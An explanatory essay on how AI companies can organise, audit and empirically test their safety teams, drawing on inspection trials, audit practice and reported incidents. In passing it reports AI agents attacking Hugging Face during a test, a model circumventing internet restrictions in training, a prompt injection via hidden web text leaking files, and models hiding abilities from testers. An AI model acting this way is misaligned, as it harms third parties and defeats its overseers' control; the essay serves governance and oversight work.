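OpenAI's staff noticed misbehaving agents three times before the July attack on Hugging Face, but the tests carried on or resumed within days. So besides noticing danger, a safety team has to hear about plans while they can still change, have some power over them, and employ people who can object without much risk to themselves. Companies can arrange this in many ways, nearly all of which have drawbacks. The evidence about which ones work comes mostly from accident inquiries and correlations.

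### Who should the head of safety report to?

If the head of safety reports to the executive in charge of launches, every warning goes through the person it would inconvenience most, who can soften it, hold it back or ask for more proof. A direct line to the board gives warnings another route. The best statistical evidence is that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had higher share returns in the 2007–08 crisis. But those banks chose the arrangement themselves, so other differences may explain their returns, and share returns don't measure safety.

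Reporting directly to the board helps only if the directors understand what they hear. Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them only what they want to hear. His example is the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. A second source of information might have helped them, but Schuett admits it is hard to tell what it would have changed.

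Access to the board doesn't make an adviser independent. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that he had advised OpenAI's executives and board but left partly to be more independent.

### The power to stop a launch

Giving a safety team a veto instead of an advisory role shifts the burden of persuasion to managers, who must convince the team to let them continue. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme is the best evidence for a veto. But a team that can stop launches will sometimes stop safe ones, and if dangerous launches are rare, most of its stops may be mistakes.

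Suppose a company plans 40 launches a year, two of them dangerous. Its safety team stops 80% of the dangerous launches and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous launches and 3.8 safe ones a year, so 70% of its stops are false alarms. If each stop lasts three months and costs $30 million, the false alarms cost $114 million a year. That may be a good price for avoiding one or two disasters. But managers will notice the false alarms far more often than the disasters the team prevents, and they will press for a weaker veto.

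A temporary hold is cheaper. Suppose the team can hold a launch for two weeks, after which the chief executive must either extend the hold or lift it in writing. The same false alarms then cost about $18 million. The team loses the final say, and two weeks may be too short to settle the safety question. But a chief executive who overrules the team has to do so knowingly and on the record, as NASA's head did before the July 2006 shuttle launch.

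### Money and computing power

A safety team needs to be able to test a model to argue well about it. At an AI company, testing takes computing power as well as money, and the team competes for both with the people who train and sell the models. The *Columbia* inquiry found that NASA's safety staff could afford little analysis of their own, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. Neither case proves that a protected budget would have led to different decisions.

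Computing power reserved for the safety team can't be used to train models or serve customers. A team that is sure of its resources also has less reason to drop tests that never find anything. One compromise is to guarantee the team a modest share of the company's current computing power and let it ask for more. If the team reports every refused request to the board, the directors can see which tests it had to skip.

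### Hearing early or staying independent

Plans are easiest to change before anyone has acted on them. A safety researcher who hears that colleagues are about to train an unusually persistent model can suggest different training tasks right away. Six months later, adopting the same suggestion might require retraining the model.

Safety specialists who work inside the engineering teams hear about dangerous plans early but may not feel free to object, while a separate team can object freely but may hear too late. Suppose embedded specialists hear about 90% of dangerous plans in time but press their objections to only half of those, while a separate team hears about half in time and presses its objections to 90% of those. Either arrangement produces timely objections to 45% of dangerous plans (0.9 × 0.5). A team that heard as early as the specialists and objected as freely as the separate team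 would raise timely objections to 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

Nobody has measured these rates at an AI company, but both kinds of failure happen. Boeing's certification engineers worked close to the designs and felt pressure from their employer. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July alarm didn't know what another team had seen in May. A company could get closer to 81% by having the head of safety set the embedded specialists' pay, and by forbidding large training runs until the safety team has had the plan for, say, a week.

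Even with a separate manager, a specialist who spends years with the same engineers may stop questioning their assumptions. Moving her every year or so would help, but each time the company would lose some of what she had learned. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar problem with auditors from technical or safety teams, who may have to check controls they recently helped design. A cooling-off period before they audit their former team reduces this conflict, but it also keeps the people who know the controls best from checking them.

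### Expertise, pay and promotion

A safety team needs people who can find flaws that good engineers have missed. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, even a team with the right skills might have failed without access to the model's internal workings and training data, so a company has to give its team that access too. Assigning such people to safety takes them away from improving the product, and rival companies want to hire them.

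Pay can discourage good people from speaking up. If a safety researcher's bonus depends on launching on time, she can lose money by raising a concern that delays the launch. Shares have a similar effect, though it may be smaller than people expect. A researcher with $2 million in shares loses $20,000 if a delay lowers the price by 1%. She may risk more by upsetting the manager who decides whether to promote her.

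Evidence from banks and mortgage lenders is mixed on whether well-paid risk managers reduce risk, and high pay may only be a sign that the company takes the job seriously. A company could pay safety staff as much as its other researchers, but without launch bonuses, and let them reach senior posts without moving to product teams. Otherwise, ambitious researchers may avoid offending product managers they hope to work for later.

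### Protecting people who object

Companies need to set rules about dissent before a dispute arises, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows. According to Kommersant, OpenAI accused them of passing confidential information to an AI safety organisation. A company has to keep some information secret, such as details of a security flaw that could help an attacker, so it should tell staff in advance what they may share with outside investigators.

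Schuett suggests that internal auditors could receive confidential complaints. In his example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't work for the research lead and could take the case to the board. Because the auditors are part of the company, the engineer could show them secret evidence without leaking it.

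Schuett acknowledges that handling employees' safety complaints isn't a typical job for auditors. It could take up much of their time, and some complaints will be mistaken or malicious. Strong protection for employees who complain makes it harder to dismiss one who has mishandled secrets, because the dismissal may look like retaliation. A company could reduce this problem by having someone outside the employee's chain of command review any dismissal that follows a safety complaint.

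### The Three Lines Model and one release decision

The Three Lines Model helps companies assign these jobs. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are mainly responsible for managing its risks. The second line advises them, monitors the risks and challenges their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board.

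For example, hidden text on a web page could trick the AI agent from the first section into giving away private files. The product team, as the first line, has to fix the problem, so it builds a filter. The safety team, as the second line, decides in advance that no more than 1% of attacks may succeed, then tries 1,000 attacks. Four succeed, or 0.4%, so it reports that the agent has passed.

The internal auditors can check the safety team's test without repeating the attacks. They ask how the team chose the attacks and find that all 1,000 used only web pages, although the agent also reads documents. They also find that the team tested last month's version of the agent. The 0.4% figure is correct, but it doesn't describe the product the company is about to sell. The chief executive still makes the decision, but the board now knows that the test can't justify the release. Schuett similarly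 distinguishes the chief risk officer, who reports how large the risk is, from the head of audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report.

The model works less well when a group belongs to two lines. If the safety team had built the filter itself, it would have been testing its own work. At OpenAI, research and safety have reported to the same executive since July 2026, so she may have the final say in any dispute between the first two lines.

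Three lines of defense can also make people more likely to assume that someone else has checked. Schuett warns that uncoordinated checks can leave gaps and tire the board with reports. Most listed companies use the model, which shows that it is practical but not that it prevents disasters.

### The case for internal audit at AI companies

Schuett wrote in 2024 that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function, though he could see only public information. He argued that such a function would find faulty safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture, and protect whistleblowers.

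His first argument is mainly about tests of AI models, which he thinks can mislead a company in four ways. The company may not test for the relevant ability. A model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The people who run the tests may have built the model and want to release it. And a model that can deceive its testers may hide its abilities. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests, try to predict new test results from old ones, and challenge optimistic interpretations. If they had the technical skill, they could test the model for deception themselves.

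Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff, because a company could complete all the paperwork without seriously assessing its safeguards.

Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. The first is that audits take up staff time and can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might also have been good for the company, because rushed products can be costly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But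 an auditor who checked Google's risk management might not have noticed a wrong answer in a demonstration, so this example is weak evidence for internal audit.

The second limit is capture. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so Schuett also recommends outside assessors. The third is that audit depends on skilled people, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. He plausibly concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits, but he doesn't estimate the size of either. His case relies largely on experience in other industries.

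### Staffing, timing and secrets

Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions that Schuett left open. They compare three ways to staff internal audit.

| Staffing | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | They know the company and can work within its security systems | Outsiders may not trust their findings |
| Employees with outside specialists | Outside expertise and credibility, while employees handle the most sensitive material | Responsibility can become unclear |
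| An outside firm | Quick to set up, and looks independent | Secrets leave the company, and the firm may also be trying to sell it other services |

They favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists when needed. A company can change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo used an outside firm for its audits in 2018, then a mix of outside and in-house auditors, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

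Timing the audits is harder. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. If an AI company releases a major model every 110 days, it will release about three between annual audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, around half the time between releases. More frequent audits also take time from the safety staff, who must answer the auditors' questions instead of looking for dangers.

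The right frequency therefore depends on what the auditors are checking. Decision rules and reporting lines change slowly, so Gomez and colleagues think an annual audit suits them. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date much faster, because models change and people find new ways around the safeguards. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether monitoring logs are complete, but someone has to check that the software works correctly.

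Security limits what auditors can see, and so how much they can conclude. Organisation charts and policies are fairly safe to share, but they describe only what the company intends to do. Auditors can learn what staff actually do from interviews and incident records. They may also need a model's test results, logs or weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

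Companies can give auditors partial access. OpenAI, for example, let Apollo Research examine the written reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If auditors still can't see enough under such an arrangement, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check. A board that reads only the conclusion could still mistake limited assurance for a clean result.

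### Should an AI company run like a nuclear plant?

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in September 2026, wants a more thorough change than an audit department. He explained his reasons in an October article in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Reports disagree about David Robinson's job at OpenAI. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* says that OpenAI promoted him in 2024 to lead its Safety Systems team, but this is probably wrong because Johannes Heidecke had that job. Robinson wrote, "I led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) says, citing Bloomberg, that he led transparency work on the safety team.

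According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, Robinson oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework. He was therefore well placed to see how OpenAI prepared for launches, but he didn't run its safety organisation.

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding its problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argues that this "guarantees periodic failures", as Asianet Newsable quotes him, and that such failures may become unacceptable as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to run more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a catastrophe. He says they should learn from people who already manage dangerous technology, and that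 before building much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that the models behave safely when nobody is watching.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in 1,000 attempts (0.1³). But if the agent also has a 2% chance of finding a single flaw that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator password, the chance of total failure rises to about 2.1%, roughly 21 times as high. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. AI companies know much less about which of their safeguards share a weakness, so using the same number of layers as a nuclear plant wouldn't give them the same protection.

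The argument for learning through deployment is that tests miss problems, as OpenAI found when employees tried its model on long tasks. Nuclear plants and submarines also became safer partly through failure, since new safety programmes followed the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of *Thresher*. Robinson would presumably reply that those industries could survive their early accidents, but that an accident with a much more capable AI system might leave no chance to try again.

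The incidents he cites are better evidence for his call for stronger protection inside the company than for his criticism of iterative deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and the model that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions was in training, so slower public releases would not have prevented either. A company could still learn by trial and error if it started with a few users, limited what the model could reach, and widened access only after fixing what went wrong.

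According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. He also said OpenAI was tightening the security of its research and testing environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. He didn't address whether periodic failures are acceptable. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra supports part of his reply, but the pauses that followed incidents fit Robinson's description better.

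### What the rules ask for

Robinson thinks stronger incentives for safety will have to come from outside the companies. Some rules already exist, but a company can meet a duty to have a safety function by appointing someone. A duty to show that the function works requires evidence, such as a test of whether the company's monitoring catches misbehaving agents.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to decide and document who is responsible for assessing how well they identify, reduce and monitor the most serious risks (commitment 8). The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies choose who does this work, so they can use internal auditors but don't have to. The quality of the assessment also matters, because a board could receive a report every year even if nobody had tested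 the company's safeguards.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also give staff who work on such risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must update directors on those reports at least quarterly. These duties give outsiders published documents to check and protect some dissent, but a company can comply with a weak framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

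Illinois's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they honestly believe is a serious danger to public safety, even if no law has been broken. That could matter to an AI researcher, because a model can be dangerous without violating any rule.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for a board committee and an outside auditor. The committee may achieve little alone, since the banks that had to create one under Dodd-Frank didn't become detectably safer. The auditor could add more if the company gives them access to incident records and working safeguards. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts could approve a company whose monitoring doesn't work.

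## How could a company test whether its safety team works?

A company can learn more about its safety team from an experiment than from its policies. It could choose some of its lower-risk projects at random for a full safety review, then later compare the number of serious defects in those projects with the number in the rest. Researchers have tested workplace inspections in the United States this way. A company can't leave the review of its most dangerous projects to chance, but it can test those reviews by other means.

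### Inspections assigned by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The abstract's confidence intervals seem to be in logarithms, and converted to percentages they run from about 2% to 16% for injuries and from 8% to 40% for costs.

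Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, explained that inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident or a complaint. A simple comparison would therefore suffer from both the selection effect and regression to the mean. Choosing workplaces by lottery removes both biases.

The researchers also had to avoid detection bias, because inspectors often order a company to keep a more complete injury log. They counted insurance claims instead of the injuries in the log, because an inspection doesn't change a company's reasons for recording claims.

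The study also worked because injuries are common enough in dangerous industries for a 9% change to be detectable across 818 firms. Fatal explosions at the same firms would have been far too rare for a change of that size to show up.

The study fell short of a clinical trial, and the US Department of Labor rated its causal evidence only "moderate" in a review of the same title. The researchers didn't know the full list from which the regulator had drawn, so they chose the comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. A few of those firms may have been randomly selected for inspection but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

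The same researchers later obtained complete lists from the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). But many workplaces didn't get what the lottery had assigned them. Inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others by the fourth year, according to the online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*.

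In the published article, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The 3% estimate is probably lower partly because it doesn't account for those swaps. Inspections therefore probably prevent injuries, though the reduction is modest.

### A lottery for safety reviews

A safety review at an AI company is like an inspection, in that someone from outside a project looks for hazards and asks for repairs. Suppose a company starts several hundred small projects a year, such as an agent that sorts customers' e-mail or a tool that connects a model to a calendar. Its safety team has time to review about half of them in full, and the rest get a standard checklist.

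The company first sets aside every project that must get a full review, such as new frontier models and agents with free access to the internet. It then chooses by lottery which of the remaining projects get one. Since the team couldn't have reviewed them all, the trial needn't reduce the number of reviews. OSHA also held its lottery because it couldn't inspect every workplace. Each local office entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many from the list.

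The lottery would still miss some of the riskiest projects, which a good team would have picked. Johnson and his co-authors estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. An AI company would give up some safety during the trial, but it could learn from the results which projects benefit most from a review.

Six months after each launch, testers search the project for serious defects without knowing which group it was in. They spend the same amount of time on every project and use the same methods. Counting the defects that the safety team reported would bring back detection bias. The engineers shouldn't know the tests in advance. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff on such an arrangement, in which Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts.

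Suppose the testers find a serious defect in 20% of the projects that got only the checklist, and that a full review lowers this to 10%. The formula used earlier for accidents, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power, gives the number of projects needed in each group:

n = 2.8² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.20 − 0.10)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 200

With 200 projects in each group, the company should expect about 40 projects with serious defects in one group and 20 in the other. A large company might run this test in a year or two, whereas a comparison of rare accidents would need 2,300 organisation-years per group. If the reviews only lower the defect rate from 20% to 15%, the company needs about 900 projects in each group to detect the difference.

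The company also has to enforce the lottery. OSHA staff told the researchers that local offices faced no consequences for leaving inspections undone. The company should compare the groups as the lottery formed them, because managers who obtain an extra review for a project probably have a reason to worry about it. But each project that doesn't follow its lottery assignment makes the groups more alike. If 78% of the chosen projects and 28% of the others got a full review, the same rates as OSHA's inspections, the defect rates would be 12.2% and 17.2%, and the company would need about 780 projects in each group instead of 200.

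A clear result would show only that a full review prevents more defects than a checklist does in ordinary projects. Those defects are evidence about the risk of catastrophe only if the two share causes. The injury rate at BP's refinery was a poor guide to that risk because injuries there had different causes from catastrophes. The testers may also miss faults that appear in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them. The company should therefore also count the serious defects that users report.

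### Projects that affect one another

An engineer who learns of a flaw from a safety review may warn a colleague whose project got only the checklist. This helps the company, but it leads the trial to underestimate the effect of reviews, because the checklist group is supposed to show what happens without them. If reviewed projects have a defect rate of 10%, and such warnings lower the checklist group's rate from 20% to 16%, the measured difference will be six percentage points instead of ten.

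Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) measured this kind of effect in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*. When OSHA inspected one workplace at random, the rate of serious injuries at the same firm's other sites fell by 2.2% over the next four years. Among those in the same region, it fell by 7.7%. They found no detectable effect on neighbouring firms.

The usual remedy is to draw lots for whole teams that share people and code, so that most warnings stay within one group. But projects from one team tend to resemble each other, so each additional one tells the researchers less. The required number grows by a factor of

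1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of projects per team and ρ is the correlation between projects in the same team. With five projects per team and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4. The company then needs about 280 projects, or 56 teams, in each group.

Engineers may also work differently when they know a review is possible. They may take more care because someone might check, or less because they expect the safety team to catch their mistakes. OSHA's inspectors arrived unannounced, and a company could similarly hold the lottery only after engineers have finished a design, so that both groups work under the same expectation. The trial would then measure the effect of the review itself but not any benefit from the threat of one, a limitation Levine acknowledged in his own study.

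### Reviewers who know they are being tested

The safety team will know about the trial and may work harder than usual. If the results are good, the company may later cut the hours spent on each review and lose the benefit without noticing.

The company can reduce this problem by running the trial for at least a year, since few people keep up a special effort that long, and by limiting each review to the number of hours it took before the trial. If the reviews prevent many defects in the first three months and few in the last three, the early results probably reflect extra effort. The company can also plant a few faults without warning, as airports do when they insert images of bombs into baggage scans, and keep doing so after the trial ends. A drop in the detection rate would then show that the reviewers had relaxed.

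### Launches that always need a review

A company can randomise when departments start using a better review procedure, even though it would be irresponsible to randomise whether a new frontier model is reviewed at all. Suppose the safety team has designed a stricter procedure and 12 departments build high-stakes products. Each quarter, three more departments, chosen at random, adopt the procedure while the rest keep the existing review. In the second quarter, the company can compare the six departments that use the new procedure with the six that don't.

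This comparison is fairer than one between this year and last year because the departments face the same new models and competition in that quarter. A difference-in-differences analysis can also adjust for lasting differences between departments. With only 12 departments, though, the company would detect only a large improvement. The staggered introduction also has the limitation that it tests a change to the team's methods rather than the value of having a team.

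A company could also have two groups review the same model without talking to each other. Suppose group A finds 12 serious flaws, group B finds 10, and eight are on both lists. Group A found eight of B's 10, which suggests that it catches about 80% of flaws. If so, the model has about 15 serious flaws in total (12 / 0.8). Together, the groups found 14 different flaws, so about one probably remains.

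This estimate is too optimistic if some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard, or if the two groups had the same training and share a blind spot. The method also takes twice as many reviewers. But if the lists barely overlapped for even a single model, the company would learn that each group had missed most of what the other found.

Outside judges can test the team's decisions as well as its ability to find flaws. The company gives them the files on, say, 30 past launches, including the plans and test results. It removes the team's recommendation so that the judges don't defer to it, and any information about what happened after the launch so that they don't judge with hindsight. Each judge decides alone whether the launch should have gone ahead.

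If the judges would have stopped six of the 30 launches and the team stopped only four of those six, the company should examine the other two closely. The judges may be wrong, so the company should treat their verdict as a second opinion.

The judges also depend on the evidence the team collected. In the earlier example of the agent that leaked files, the success rate alone would have looked reassuring. The judges therefore need to be able to ask what the team didn't test. Transluce, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, is doing something close to this. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

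### Does the team pay for itself?

The benefit of a workplace inspection is fairly easy to estimate. If an inspection prevents 2.4 serious injuries, and each costs about $50,000 (the figure Johnson and colleagues used in 2017), it saves about $120,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

A team that guards against a rare disaster has no such record of prevented harm, but a company can apply the first section's calculation for a single delay to the team's whole budget. Take a team that costs $50 million a year and guards against a harm of $10 billion:

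$50 million / $10 billion = 0.005

The team repays its cost if it lowers the yearly probability of the harm by half a percentage point, for example from 1.5% to 1%. This doesn't show that the team achieves such a reduction, but it gives the directors a specific number to debate.

The answer changes a lot if the team's product delays also cost $100 million a year, or if the company would pay for only $2 billion of the damage and outsiders would bear the rest.

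| Harm counted | Reduction needed, team's budget only | Reduction needed, budget and delays |
|---|---|---|
| All $10 billion | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| The company's $2 billion | 2.5 points | 7.5 points |

A team can't remove more risk than there is. If the yearly probability would be 1% without the team, even a perfect team couldn't reduce it by 1.5 points, so a company that counted only its own losses would have no financial reason to keep even the cheapest version in the table. A delay may cost society less than it costs the company, because customers may buy from a rival instead.

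Lawsuits can bring a company's incentives closer to society's by making it pay for more of the harm it causes. California's case against OpenAI could do this. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

The lottery can help with the break-even test only if we assume how much of the reduction in ordinary defects carries over to disasters. If full reviews halve both the number of ordinary defects and the risk of disaster, a team that must lower that risk by 0.5 percentage points to break even is worth its cost wherever the risk would otherwise be at least 1%. If only a fifth of the benefit carries over, so that the team lowers the risk of disaster by 10%, the risk would have to be at least 5%. If the team also prevents 20 ordinary defects a year that would have cost $500,000 each, it saves $10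 million, and the reduction in disaster risk it needs falls from 0.5 to 0.4 percentage points.

### Who should run the test?

Neither the safety team nor the product managers should run the lottery, because both have an interest in the result. Internal auditors could run it and keep the records, while outsiders search the projects for defects and report to the board.

The outsiders could be embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a time instead of testing a finished model from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, speak with staff and examine how the company uses its models. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026),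 argued that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because that problem arose much earlier. It also noted that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

OpenAI's first four assessments, announced in November, are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The most relevant assessment may be an eight-week follow-up that OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027, which is to include information on how test results affect release decisions.

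A lottery of projects would take longer than any of these assessments, because the testers would have to wait six months after each launch. Too little time also lowers the quality of the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

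The evaluators would need the full list of projects, the lottery results, the safety team's reports and the record of managers' decisions. They would also need to test the finished products and talk to any employee who worked on them. But they wouldn't need the models' weights or training data. OpenAI's current assessors already receive source code and unreleased versions of models, so secrecy would be a weak reason to refuse a lottery.

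A firm that hopes to keep a large client has a financial reason to find that the client's safety team works. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

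The companies have also tried to control what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies were still seeking strict control as of 5 October.

Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information. Its agreement with Apollo doesn't allow OpenAI to ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The number of defects in each group would reveal few trade secrets, so a company could promise before the trial to publish it whatever the result.

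### Which results would count as failure?

A company that chooses its standard after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its safety team meets. The researchers who studied OSHA's lottery published beforehand an analysis plan that named one main outcome. The result for that outcome narrowly missed statistical significance, and Arnold Ventures called it highly suggestive but "not yet strong evidence". Without the plan, the researchers could have searched for an outcome that looked better.

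The reviews fail if the 95% confidence interval rules out the ten-point reduction in the defect rate that the company hoped for. They pass if the whole interval shows a reduction, and otherwise the result is inconclusive. This rule is better than counting "no significant difference" as failure, because a small trial may miss a real benefit. With 200 projects in each group, useless reviews would fail about 70% of the time and pass by luck about 2.5% of the time. Reviews that halved the defect rate would pass about 80% of the time.

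The company should also set a limit for each of the other tests. The numbers here are examples, and a board might reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Test | Counts as failure if |
|---|---|
| Lottery of projects | The results rule out a ten-point fall in the defect rate |
| Two independent reviews | Either group misses more than half of the serious flaws the other found |
| Outside judges | They would have stopped more than two of the 30 launches that the team approved |
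| Break-even | The reduction needed is greater than the whole estimated risk |
| Access | The evaluators can't obtain complete records for at least 90% of projects |

The last limit prevents a company from passing by withholding its worst cases. If the evaluators can't see enough to judge, they should report that the company failed to show that its team works, which leaves open whether the team does work.

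The directors should also decide beforehand how they will respond to each kind of failure. For example, the reviewed projects may have as many defects as the others, even though the records show that the team found most of those defects before launch and managers did not fix them. Replacing the reviewers would not help in that case. The directors should instead stop managers from launching a product with a known serious defect unless someone senior accepts the risk in writing.
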